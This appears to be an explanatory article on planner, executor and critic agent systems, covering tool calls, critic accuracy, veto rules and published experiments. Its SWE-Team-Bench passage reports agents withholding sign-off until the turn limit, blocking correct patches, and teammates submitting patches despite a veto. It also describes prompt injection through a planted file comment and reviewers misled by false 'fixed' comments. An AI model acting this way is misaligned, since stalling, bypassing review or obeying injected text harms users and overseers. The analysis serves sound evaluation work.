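# Planner, executor and critic agents: tool permissions, shared state and code auditing

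## The parts of a planner, executor and critic system

A planner, executor and critic system splits a task among several agents built on large language models. The planner turns a request into steps and, in some systems, states what will count as success. The executor carries out the steps by writing code and calling software tools. The critic judges the work and either accepts it or sends it back. Developers use these systems for programming, data analysis and other jobs with many steps, where an early error can spoil the later ones.

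Some papers call the critic a reviewer, verifier, evaluator or auditor, and the executor a coder or generator. Some systems leave a role out. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveys designs with a single agent, planner-executor pairs with no critic, and coder-reviewer pairs with no planner.

### Agents and tool calls

The word "agent" had many meanings until recently. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal implies a stopping condition, and the record of earlier steps in the conversation serves as the agent's short-term memory.

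A language model only produces text, so it needs some way to act. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes the usual mechanism. A developer's program sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Software outside the model then runs the operation, such as a database query or a file change, and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes again. The model can then request another tool, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer, reaches a length limit or refuses to continue.

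Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, uses the term for everything through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and resumes work. The choice of harness affects safety as well as convenience. In an April 2026 article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic counts the harness as one of four layers that together determine an agent's behaviour, along with the model, the tools and the environment. A careless setting in the harness, tools or environment can expose a well-trained model to attack.

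### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

Without a common format, developers would have to write separate code to connect each AI application to each tool. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect the two sides (Granados, Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of July 2026, its main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month.

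Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and an application such as a coding assistant connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that deals with tool calls, defines two central messages. One asks the server for its list of tools, and the server replies with each tool's name, a description and a formal schema of its inputs. The other calls a tool. Without its identifiers and version fields, a request to read a file looks like this:

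```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "dates/parse.py"}}}
```

The server returns text or structured data, with a flag if the operation failed. The specification distinguishes faulty requests, such as a call to a nonexistent tool, from execution failures, such as a value out of range. Applications should pass execution failures back to the model, which can often correct the arguments and try again.

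The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, removed sessions, so a server no longer relies on a connection to keep track of earlier requests. If a tool needs to carry information from one call to the next, the server issues an identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, and the model includes it as an argument in later calls. HTTP requests now also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can use it to authorise a call without reading the message body. The maintainers plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

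The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the format of a tool call but doesn't determine whether the call should be made. Its overview says that applications must get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. MCP also doesn't define the division of work into planner, executor and critic, which is implemented in the harness.

### One request from start to finish

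Suppose a user asks such a system to "fix the failing date parser in this repository" and attaches the project's bug report. A date parser is a function that turns text such as 31/12/2026 into a date the program can use. According to the report, a test fails on that string, and the project always puts the day before the month.

The planner writes four steps: run the tests, read the parser, correct it, run the tests again. It also writes acceptance criteria, the conditions that the result must meet:

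- the failing test passes;
- all the other tests still pass;
- every date with slashes reads day first;
- the test files stay unchanged.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis. Its planner declares the criteria before any work begins, and a user must approve the plan before the executors start.

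The executor's first tool call runs the tests. 41 pass and one fails, with the message that a month must lie between 1 and 12. The second call reads the parser, which takes the first number as the month. The third call writes a patch that swaps the two numbers whenever the first is greater than 12. The fourth runs the tests again, and all 42 pass. The executor reports that it has finished.

The critic compares the patch with the criteria. The string 31/12/2026 now works, but 03/04/2026 is still read as 4 March instead of 3 April, because 3 is a possible month and so the code doesn't swap the two numbers. No existing test covers that case. The critic rejects the patch and gives the example. The executor rewrites the function so that the first number is always the day, reruns the tests and resubmits the patch, and the critic accepts it.

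The system needs a stopping rule because the executor and critic could otherwise go back and forth without end. Here, work stops when the critic accepts it or after three rejections, in which case the problem returns to the user. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues use a similar rule, in which a rejected result goes back to the team that produced it to try again under the same plan. The system brings in the user for a new plan only after repeated failures. A person also decides when critics reject the same work for conflicting reasons. In a trial on nine invoices from three vendors, a critic found required fields missing from the extracted data, and the system needed four, two and two attempts to satisfy the criteria for the three formats.

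### What each agent sees and writes

The agents in the example don't need to see the same things. The division below simplifies the one in *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which provides 851 task templates for testing teams of agents. *TeamBench* runs each role in a separate container, so the operating system enforces the limits on each role.

| Agent | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
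| Planner | Bug report, messages | Plan and messages |
| Executor | Short brief, messages, code, test logs | Code, test logs, messages |
| Critic | Bug report, messages, code, test logs | Verdict and messages |

Only the executor can run commands. It never sees the bug report, so it doesn't know that the day comes first unless the planner passes that rule on. Without the rule, swapping the numbers looks like a good repair. Even a rule that the planner passes on may have little effect. Kim and colleagues traced key terms from the full requirements through 792 runs. On average, the planner's messages contained 79% of the terms, but only 24% appeared in the executor's tool inputs and outputs. The second figure is a lower bound, since an executor can follow a rule without repeating its words.

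Shared state is anything that one agent writes and another later reads. In the example, it includes the plan, the messages, the parser file, the test logs and the critic's explanation of its rejection. The logs need care because a critic that cannot run commands has only the executor's record of the test run. If that record is wrong, the critic's review starts from a false premise. In a system that Anthropic built to write complete applications, the agents communicated only through files. One agent wrote a file, and the next read it and replied in the same file or a new one.

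Other designs restrict what passes between agents. In the system of Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, agents write code that runs remotely and receive summaries of the results, so large tables and raw tool outputs stay out of the models' context. The managing layer receives the approved output without the failed attempts. This saves space and keeps irrelevant detail away from the planner, but it also hides how many attempts the output took.

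### Where the critic sits

A critic can review the plan before any work starts. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) uses one that checks whether each step names a concrete tool with concrete arguments. Its instructions forbid objections about style, and it approves by default because models tend to find too many faults when they correct themselves. For the date parser, a plan critic could notice that the plan omits the day-first rule, but it could not catch the faulty swap because no code exists yet.

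A critic that checks each step can act before or after the tool runs. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), it approves or rejects every proposed action. Its detailed instructions on retries require it to approve a failed action that the agent repeats after correcting a malformed argument, but allow it to reject the repetition if the action itself was impossible. The verifier in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) works after execution. It checks whether the result meets the step's objective, whether the arguments match the user's intent, whether the tool ran without errors, and whether the step respected limits such as access permissions. If any check fails, the planner receives feedback. Only a critic that acts before the tool runs can prevent a harmful action, but it requires an extra model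 call every time.

A critic that reviews the finished work has the most evidence. In the example, it finds the problem with 03/04/2026 by reading the patch, the logs and the criteria together. But by then, any message the executor sent or file it deleted can't be undone. A system can also use critics at several points, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues use separate ones for plans, code and outputs. The critic's position can change as well. In Anthropic's application builder, the critic at first graded each stage of the work, and the developer moved it to the end of the run once a stronger model could manage without the stages.

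### Measuring a critic

Two kinds of error matter, and they pull against each other. A strict critic rejects good work, and a lenient one lets bad work through. Suppose a critic reviews 100 submissions, of which a reliable outside check shows that 40 are wrong and 60 correct:

| | Critic rejects | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong work | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct work | 6 | 54 | 60 |

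The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of wrong work that the critic rejects, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work that it accepts, 10 of 40, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it rejects, 6 of 60, or 10%.

Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests, combines the two sides:

J = catch rate − false rejection rate = 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65

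A perfect critic has a J of 1. J is a better guide than the catch rate alone because it also counts false rejections. A critic that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but also a false rejection rate of 100%, so its J is 0, the same as for a critic that accepts everything or decides by coin toss.

It still leaves out how often the executor is wrong. If only 10 of the 100 submissions were wrong, the same critic would catch seven or eight of them and reject nine correct ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. A critic that is useful with a weak executor may therefore be a hindrance with a strong one.

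Real critics can perform much worse than the invented one. In the *TeamBench* runs where critics gave a verdict, they accepted 49.4% of the submissions that failed an automatic grader and rejected fewer than 19% of those that passed. That implies a catch rate of about 51% and a J of at least 0.32.

### What can go wrong

In the date-parser example, the executor makes the mistake, but the other parts of the system can fail too. A bad plan can lead competent agents to produce the wrong result. The developer of Anthropic's application builder kept its planner away from technical detail for fear that an early error would spread into the code. A tool result can also contain malicious instructions. If someone has left a comment in the parser file telling AI agents to upload the project's passwords, the comment enters the executor's context as text, just as the user's request did, and the executor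 may obey it. This is called prompt injection, and it happens when an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, file or tool result as an instruction. The critic can also be wrong, even after it has found the fault. In early runs of Anthropic's system, the critic identified real problems, then decided they were minor and approved the work.

Developers disagree about the remedy. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues give separate critics a veto, on the principle that an agent should not certify its own work. Others rely on tests and similar checks, because running a program can expose faults that a reader misses. A third group would have a single agent plan and execute in one context, so that no handover can lose the day-first rule. A fourth group, concerned more with agents' actions than their answers, would have software outside the agents allow or refuse each tool call.

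## The case for separate roles and a critic with a veto

Companies get dependable work out of fallible people by dividing the work and checking it. For example, an accountant keeps the books and an outside auditor certifies them. Advocates of separate roles apply the same practice to language models. They argue that no single agent has to be reliable, provided the organisation around it stops most mistakes before anyone acts on them.

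Software teams made up of role-playing agents date from 2023, when *MetaGPT* turned a software company's standard operating procedures into sequences of prompts. Its agents had jobs such as product manager, architect, engineer and tester, and passed structured documents from one to the next. *ChatDev*, from the same year, split development into design, coding and testing, and each phase into short conversations between an instructor and an assistant. Its agents ask for missing details before they answer, which makes each step more reliable, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field.

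Those teams used roles mainly to divide labour. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, who all work for the startup Isotopes AI, want the roles to conflict as well. Their planner pushes for completeness, their executor for a practical solution and their critics for correctness, and work proceeds only when it satisfies all of them. They contrast this with two common designs. A single agent that calls one tool after another can only review itself. A parent agent that hands subtasks to parallel helpers doesn't see the assumptions behind their answers. If one helper assumes the fiscal year ends in December and another assumes March, the parent combines figures for different periods.

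### Imperfect layers

The theory comes from the study of accidents. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) argued that hospitals and other hazardous workplaces should expect mistakes and build defences against them, because no one can make staff infallible. He compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up.

A little arithmetic shows the appeal. Suppose each of three critics accepts 20% of the wrong work that reaches it, and each errs independently of the others. The share of wrong work that gets past all three is

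0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Three mediocre critics would then do better than one very good critic that accepts 5%.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* sets out the popular version of the metaphor, in which the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. Reason's own account of error makes independence harder to assume. He observed that mishaps "tend to fall into recurrent patterns", because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. He also described latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system long before an accident and that can leave lasting holes in its defences.

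An ambiguous request is a latent condition for a team of agents. The planner misreads it and writes acceptance criteria to match, and every critic then applies the wrong criteria. Suppose that 5% of all errors have a cause of this kind and no critic can see them. The same three critics now let through

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.058, or 5.8%,

about seven times as much as before. A fourth or fifth critic would hardly lower the figure.

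Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also borrow from information theory. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that people can communicate reliably over a noisy channel if they accept a lower rate of transmission. The Isotopes system treats communication between agents as a noisy channel and adds redundancy through extra detail and retries. The analogy works for details that drop out at random but less well for misunderstandings, which repetition does not correct.

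### How the Isotopes system keeps its checks apart

Much of the design aims to keep the different checks from missing the same errors. Acceptance criteria written in advance stop a critic from lowering the standard to fit what the executor produced. A critic must approve the work even if it passes automated tests. Separate critics review plans, code, charts and outputs, and each can veto work only in its own domain. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues advise developers extending the system to add a critic for a new kind of error before adding a second critic for a kind already covered.

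The agents that write code and the critics that review it run on models from different providers. This is meant to avoid mistakes that come from shared training, and how well it works depends on how much the models' mistakes differ. The code-writing agents start on fast, cheap models, and the system switches to more capable ones only after a critic rejects the work.

Each role also receives a filtered set of messages. Planners receive what the user wants and any background the system has retrieved, executors receive the steps of the plan and earlier outputs, and critics receive the results of execution. A critic that has not read the executor's reasoning is less likely to adopt it. The machine that runs the code keeps the raw data and the results, so a planner that has received total revenue can later request a breakdown by state without loading the table. According to the company, this also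 keeps personal data away from the models and lets users trace every number to code that ran. However, a critic may miss an error that a summary conceals.

Ordinary software determines which agent acts next, using a fixed set of stages and rules for moving between them, so no model chooses whether to consult the critic.

Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs (InfoQ, 2026), arrived at a similar arrangement through practical experience while developing Anthropic's application builder. Before each stage of the work, the executor proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the critic reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The stage for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. The critic then used the running application through a browser and graded it, and the stage failed if any one score fell below the threshold. Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate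 critic sceptical than to make an executor critical of its own work.

He compared this system with a single agent by asking each for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's game ignored the player's input, while the full system produced a playable one at more than 20 times the cost. But Anthropic reports only one run of each, and the planner had expanded the request to 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

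### A veto or a vote

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) sorts the ways agents can settle a disagreement into consensus, voting and the decision of a judge. In voting, agents may have one vote each, divide up to 25 points among the answers, or list every answer they approve of.

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) defines a veto rule under which the system accepts a proposal only if every module accepts it. The alternative in that experiment is a weighted score, in which each module answers a questionnaire and "no", "partial" and "yes" count as 0, 0.5 and 1. A high mark in one place can then offset a low mark in another. A veto prevents an elegant chart from compensating for a wrong total in this way.

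Whether a veto beats a majority depends on what the critics can see. Take three critics that each catch 75% of the wrong work they are able to judge and reject 10% of correct work, and suppose they err independently. If all three can see every fault, a veto catches 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and a majority catches 84%. If each fault is visible to only one specialist, the other two reject the work no more often than they reject correct work, and the figures change sharply:

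| Rule | Catch rate, fault visible to all three | Catch rate, fault visible to one | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One veto is enough | 98% | 80% | 27% |
| Majority must reject | 84% | 15% | 3% |

When critics are interchangeable, a majority vote scores higher than a veto on Youden's J (the catch rate minus the false rejection rate), at 0.82 against 0.71. When critics are specialists, the veto scores higher, at 0.53 against 0.12, because a majority outvotes the one critic that can detect the problem. This is the best argument for the Isotopes design, whose critics are specialists, although every critic with a veto adds its own false rejections to the total.

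*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes an experiment in which parties with private knowledge accept or refuse edits to a decision rule they share. All the approval rules had faults. A two-thirds majority passed an edit that harmed one party, with the votes of the two it didn't affect. Unanimity let a party that was wrong block a correct repair. The veto also leaked information. By making nine proposals and watching the responses, one party estimated another's secret limit at 37, when the true figure was 38. The conflicts were resolved under a rule that let a veto stand only if an outside test house re-measured the disputed cases. These parties had competing interests, unlike critics that work for one user, but a critic's veto is also worth more when someone can check the reason for it.

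*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) contains 250 software repair tasks in which four or five agents act for different people, each with private files. In 150 of the tasks, an agent responsible for quality, security or releases must sign off, which gives it a veto. In the tests of three recent models, the software failed to give these agents their database records, so their only evidence was their notes.

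Claude Opus 5.5 withheld its sign-off in 120 of the 150 runs. In 114 of those, the team waited until it had used up its limit of more than 90 turns, although its completed runs took a median of 13. Twenty of the Opus runs that ran out of turns had produced a correct patch. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the agents withheld sign-off in 52 runs, and a teammate submitted the patch anyway in 49 of them. With DeepSeek-V3.2, they withheld it in 68 runs, and a teammate submitted the patch anyway in 64. A veto therefore needs software that enforces it and a way to escalate when evidence is missing, and the Isotopes system has both.

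Full approval was weak evidence of a correct patch. Among runs that completed every required review, approval and test record, 37% of the patches from GPT-6.1 Sol passed the official tests, compared with 27% from Opus 5.5 and 19% from DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures probably understate what reviewers can do, because the agents' testing tool recorded a test run without executing the project's real tests. Many patches also failed because they included a comment that the benchmark had added to the files and that wasn't in the original project.

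### The 522 sessions

The main evidence for the Isotopes design is a record of 522 production sessions in financial analysis:

| Stage | Sessions reaching it | Resolved there | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 522 | 130 | 392 |
| Code and chart critics | 392 | 344 | 48 |
| Output critic | 48 | 7 | 41 |

Users rejected the remaining 41. The code and chart critics resolved 344 sessions, 337 of them through the code critic. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that their critics cut the error rate from 75% to 7.9%.

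The 75% is the share of sessions in which a critic demanded changes. Nobody measured how often the rejected work was correct. The paper acknowledges this limitation and argues that retries correct mistaken rejections, since later attempts converge towards approval. But a retry costs money and can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

False rejections could account for a large part of the 75%. In the invoice trial described earlier, a critic reviewed each of the job's eight steps at least once. If a critic wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps, even an executor that makes no mistakes would have to redo at least one step in 57% of such jobs (1 − 0.9⁸).

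The 7.9% is uncertain too, because it relies on users to notice errors. This can be hard, as in the invoice trial, where tables with required fields missing still had the right structure and later steps would have run without errors. If a user accepted such a table, the session would count as a success. Other users may have rejected correct work because they disliked the wording or the colours of a chart. The counts also show no user rejections among sessions that passed every critic at the first attempt. Either a clean first pass strongly predicts that the user will accept the work, or the category was limited to sessions that nobody objected to.

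### Do the critics fail independently?

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues offer a calculation in support of the Swiss cheese model. They multiply the share of sessions with errors by the share that each layer of critics missed, 0.75 × 0.122 × 0.854, and get 7.8%, which they say matches the 7.9% observed. Written as counts, the calculation is

392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522.

The 392s and the 48s cancel, so the product must equal the observed rate, apart from rounding. This would be true for any set of critics, even identical ones that always miss the same errors. The paper calls independence an approximation, not a proven property, but the match doesn't support even the approximation.

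A real test would give the output critic all the wrong work and compare its catch rates on errors the code critic had caught and errors it had missed. In the production sessions, the output critic acted only on what remained and resolved 7 of 48 sessions (15%), while the code and chart critics together resolved 88% of theirs. The output critic may be weak, or the remaining errors may be hard for every critic, as we would expect if the critics tended to miss the same errors.

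The paper also treats the code and chart critics as independent layers because they never resolved the same session. They didn't overlap because they inspect different things. This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves only one layer of checking for each kind of error.

The same problem affects the paper's forecast that a fourth layer as good as the output critic would save only six more sessions. The forecast applies the same 15% rate to the last 41, as if they were no harder than the 48 before them. But Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe the last 41 as different because they involve ambiguous requests, matters of taste and unusual cases that depend on information the critics don't have. If so, another critic of the same kind might save none of them, but asking the user a question at the planning stage might save several.

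### What the revisions cost

The 392 sessions that went back for revision used 20,326 credits, the unit in which Isotopes charges its customers. First attempts used 12,484 credits and later attempts used 7,842, or 38.6% of the total, so revisions increased spending by 63%. That increase excludes the critics' first reviews, which count as first-attempt spending. Revisions increased processing time by less, taking 22% of the active total.

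A minority of sessions, the 109 that needed six or more extra attempts, used 68% of all the credits spent on revision. The 157 that needed only one or two spent about a fifth of their own credits on revision. A lower limit on retries would therefore save a lot of money, but some sessions that now recover would go back to the user instead.

### The comparison with a single agent

The production sessions have no control group, so Vijayaraghavan and colleagues ran the invoice task, which contained a known $40 discrepancy, 20 times with their own system and ten times with a single agent. The single agent expressed high confidence in all ten runs, but it found the discrepancy in six, gave a wrong amount in three and reported no discrepancy in one.

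| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isotopes system | 18 | 2 |
| Single agent | 6 | 4 |

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, gives the probability of a gap this large if the two systems were equally good. Six of the 30 runs were wrong. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance that exactly four of the six wrong runs would fall among the single agent's ten is

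C(6,4) × C(24,6) / C(30,10) = 0.067.

Adding the chances of five and six wrong runs brings the total to 0.076. The usual two-sided test also includes results at least as unlikely in the other direction, which here means no wrong runs for the single agent. That raises the value to 0.14, and researchers normally look for one below 0.05. The gap may well be real, but 30 runs in total are too few to establish it. The same success rates in 30 runs of each system would have given about 0.015.

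Even a larger sample would not show that the veto caused the difference. The Isotopes system also had a planner, several models and more computing time, and it took 4.2 minutes on average, compared with one to two for the single agent. A better control would be the same system with its critics switched off.

The paper also reports a test of self-review in which the single agent was asked to verify its answer in five runs where it had been right. In three of them, it changed to a wrong answer. This is some evidence against letting an agent certify its own work, but because all five runs began with a correct answer, accuracy could only stay the same or fall. A fair test would also include wrong answers that the agent could correct.

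The authors have a commercial interest in the result. Isotopes AI sells a data-analysis agent called Aidnn, as Gülen reported in *Isotopes AI emerges from stealth with $20 million seed funding for Aidnn* (2025). No outside group graded the 522 sessions.

### Teams with a faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) provide better-controlled evidence in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They deliberately made one agent faulty in each of six existing multi-agent systems. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make errors its teammates were unlikely to notice. In others they intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and comparing two texts.

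The damage depended on how the team was organised. On a scale of 0 to 100, average scores fell by

- 23.7 points in linear teams, where each agent hands its work to the next;
- 10.5 points in flat teams, where agents talk as equals;
- 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, where one agent stands above others that discuss the task.

All three kinds of team held up better than a single agent with the same fault. With GPT-3.5 and rewritten instructions, the single agent's score fell from 48.0 to 21.7, while linear teams scored 38.2 and hierarchical teams scored 46.6.

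Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' smaller losses to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same problem. Redundancy may matter as much as that agent's authority. In one of the hierarchical systems, two agents debate and a third judges, so if one debater is faulty, there is still a sound one. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only programmer. The study also tested only two systems of each structure. Most of the tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now very old, though the hierarchical teams also lost the least with Llama 3.1 and o1-mini.

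The closest thing to a critic in the experiment was the Inspector, an extra agent that read every message and corrected the errors it found. It had more power than a critic with a veto, since it could rewrite the work itself. Huang and colleagues also tried the Challenger, which is just an added instruction telling the existing agents to question what they receive. These are the programming scores of Self-collaboration, a linear team with an analyst, a coder and a tester:

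| | No addition | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The Inspector alone recovered 94.5% of the loss from rewritten instructions [(74.4 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3)] and 76% of the loss from corrupted messages. The paper's figure of 96.4% is the best result for the Inspector and Challenger combined. This is good evidence that a reviewer can recover most of the performance a team loses to a badly broken agent. However, the Challenger recovered 83% and 88% of these losses without adding a role, so much of the benefit came from telling agents to look for errors. When the researchers planted no fault, the Inspector raised the score by only 0.2 points, so a developer whose executor makes ordinary mistakes can't expect such large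 gains.

Faults in agents higher up the hierarchy did more harm. In an arithmetic test, one team of agents' accuracy fell from 28% to 20% when the researchers corrupted the messages of the agent that solves the problems. It fell to 14% when they also corrupted the critic's messages, and to 12% when they corrupted the planner's instead of the critic's. With rewritten instructions the gap was wider, at 14% for a faulty critic and 2% for a faulty planner. In the Isotopes system the planner also writes the criteria that the later critics apply, so the system relies heavily on the plan critic and the user who approves the plan to catch the planner's mistakes.

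The reviewers in these teams could also be too trusting. One team found a mistake in a piece of code, but approved the code when the researchers left the mistake in place and added a comment saying it had been fixed. The same kind of comment could mislead all six systems. Self-collaboration ran its code through an external compiler, so it didn't rely only on reviewers reading it. When the researchers planted syntax errors in the coder's messages, its score fell only from 76.2 to 75.6. Semantic errors, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, lowered it to 40.9.

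## The case for checks that run over critics that read

In the experiments with faulty teams, planted syntax errors barely lowered the score of the team that had a compiler. A comment claiming that a mistake had already been fixed could fool reviewers in those teams, but such a comment has no effect on a compiler. A second view of reliability, based on this contrast, is that a check is as useful as the evidence it provides. Running a test, type checker or proof checker adds a fact about the work, whereas a model that reads the work adds an opinion, and that model often has the same training as the one that produced the work.

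In the earlier example, the critic accepted 64 of 100 submissions and 54 of those were correct, so its approval raised the chance that a submission was correct from 60% to 84%. If it had accepted everything, the chance would have stayed at 60%, however convincing its explanations were.

Automatic checks differ in how much they establish. For the date parser, a pass would mean the following:

| Check | What a pass establishes |
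|---|---|
| Schema | The output has a year, a month and a day |
| Type checker | The function takes text and returns a date |
| Test | 03/04/2026 gives 3 April |
| Proof checker | Every valid date with slashes reads day first |

The schema and the type checker would both have accepted the executor's faulty first patch, and the test and the proof would have rejected it only if someone had specified the day-first rule.

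### A planner that writes the checks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give that job to the planner. Their system, VERIMAP, works in four steps:

1. The planner splits the request into subtasks and records which ones need the results of others. For each subtask it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and adds a set of verification functions. Some are short Python programs that stop with an error if a condition fails. Others are written criteria for a model to apply where the work needs judgement, as with a summary.
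2. The executor, a cheaper model, carries out one subtask with tools. It sees the instruction and the earlier results it needs, but not the user's original request.
3. The verifier runs the Python functions and has a model apply the written criteria. A single failure is enough to reject the work.
4. The coordinator passes accepted results to the next subtask. It returns rejected work to the executor with the error message, for up to three attempts by default. If the subtask still fails, the planner reads the record of the failure and writes a new plan, and execution starts again from the top. The system stops after five rounds of planning.

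An olympiad problem from the paper shows one verification function at work. The problem asks whether there is a real number x that never solves

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0,

whatever real value a takes. Collecting the terms that contain a gives

a(x² − 4)(x² + 1) + x²(x + 2)(x − 1) = 0.

For most values of x, we can solve the equation for a, so x is a solution for some a. The exceptions are 2 and −2, where the coefficient of a is zero. At x = 2 the equation becomes 16 = 0, which is false for every a, so 2 is the answer. At x = −2 it becomes 0 = 0, which is true for every a. The executor treated the two cases alike and answered {−2, 2}.

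The planner's function substitutes each proposed answer into the left-hand side of the original equation, f. In shortened form:

```python
for c in candidates:
    value = simplify(f.subs(x, c))
    assert value != 0 and a not in value.free_symbols
```

The result must be a number other than zero, with no a left in it.

| Proposed x | Value of f | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | Pass |
| −2 | 0 | Fail: x is always a solution |
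| 1 | −6a | Fail: x is a solution when a = 0 |

In a comparison system without a checking function, a model critic accepted {−2, 2} because both numbers make the coefficient zero. VERIMAP's checking function rejected −2, and the executor then answered {2}.

The function still checks less than the question requires. It would pass an empty list, because there is nothing in the list to test. It would also pass the imaginary number i, for which f equals 3 − i, although the answers must be real numbers. Xu and colleagues therefore instruct the planner to write several functions per subtask, covering the output's format, its substance and edge cases.

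### Gains, costs and missed errors

The main tests used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o mini as the executor, both long superseded. The single agent in the table is GPT-4.1 with the same tools. The team with a generic critic has a planner, executors and a model that compares each result with its instruction. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Dataset | Single agent | Team with generic critic | VERIMAP |
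|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions across several news articles) | 68.4 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (realistic programming) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 91.8 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

On BigCodeBench-Hard, VERIMAP beat the single agent by 4.05 percentage points, or three of 74 problems. Xu and colleagues highlight a 9.8-point gain on Olympiads, which they got with a stronger planner, OpenAI's o3. It solved 58.6% of the problems alone and 68.4% as part of VERIMAP. With GPT-4.1, the gain was only 0.4 points.

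Some single agents did better than VERIMAP. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of the MultiHopRAG questions alone but 64.6% as VERIMAP's planner. On HumanEval, o3 and Sonnet 4 each scored six to eight points lower when planning for a weaker executor. Xu and colleagues suggest that for tasks a model can already do easily, writing a good plan may be harder than solving the problem.

VERIMAP generally cost more than the single agent, by about a tenth of a cent per task. Python checks use few tokens, so verification on the programming tasks cost less than with the generic critic.

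Xu and colleagues also report how often each system accepted wrong work and rejected correct work. Their percentages appear to be shares of all tasks. With the generic critic on BigCodeBench-Hard, for example, 28.38% of the answers were correct and 71.62% were wrong but accepted, which adds up to 100%. Dividing by the share of wrong or correct answers before any replanning gives these estimates:

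| Dataset | VERIMAP catch rate | VERIMAP false rejection rate | Generic critic catch rate | Generic critic false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 76% | 20% | 0% | 1% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 67% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 41% | under 1% | 29% | 2% |
| Olympiads | 19% | 3% | 14% | 6% |
| MultiHopRAG | 14% | 6% | 30% | 19% |

The generic critic accepted almost every wrong program. It could have run the code, but it chose which tools to use. Because it sent almost nothing back, replanning left its BigCodeBench-Hard score unchanged, while VERIMAP's score rose from 31.1% to 40.5%. On MultiHopRAG, where nearly all of VERIMAP's checks are written criteria that a model applies, VERIMAP loses its advantage in catching errors. Both results favour checks that run, but VERIMAP also requires structured, named inputs and outputs, which may explain part of the difference.

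But checks that run can still be inaccurate. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the planner's functions rejected correct programs about as often as wrong ones, so Youden's J was close to zero. This may be partly because VERIMAP applied about 16 checks per task and rejected a program if any one of them failed. If each check wrongly failed a correct program only 2% of the time, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 28% of correct programs would be rejected. The improvement from replanning probably comes more from the extra attempts and specific error messages than from accurate detection of wrong programs.

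On Olympiad problems, the checks missed about four in five wrong answers. In the example, substitution shows that −2 is wrong, but for many competition problems you can check the answer only by solving the problem again.

The design also depends heavily on the planner. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 300 pairs of better and worse plans, the Olympiads score rose to 44.9%, but the MultiHopRAG score fell from 78.2% to 64.8%.

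### Running the code before the critic reads it

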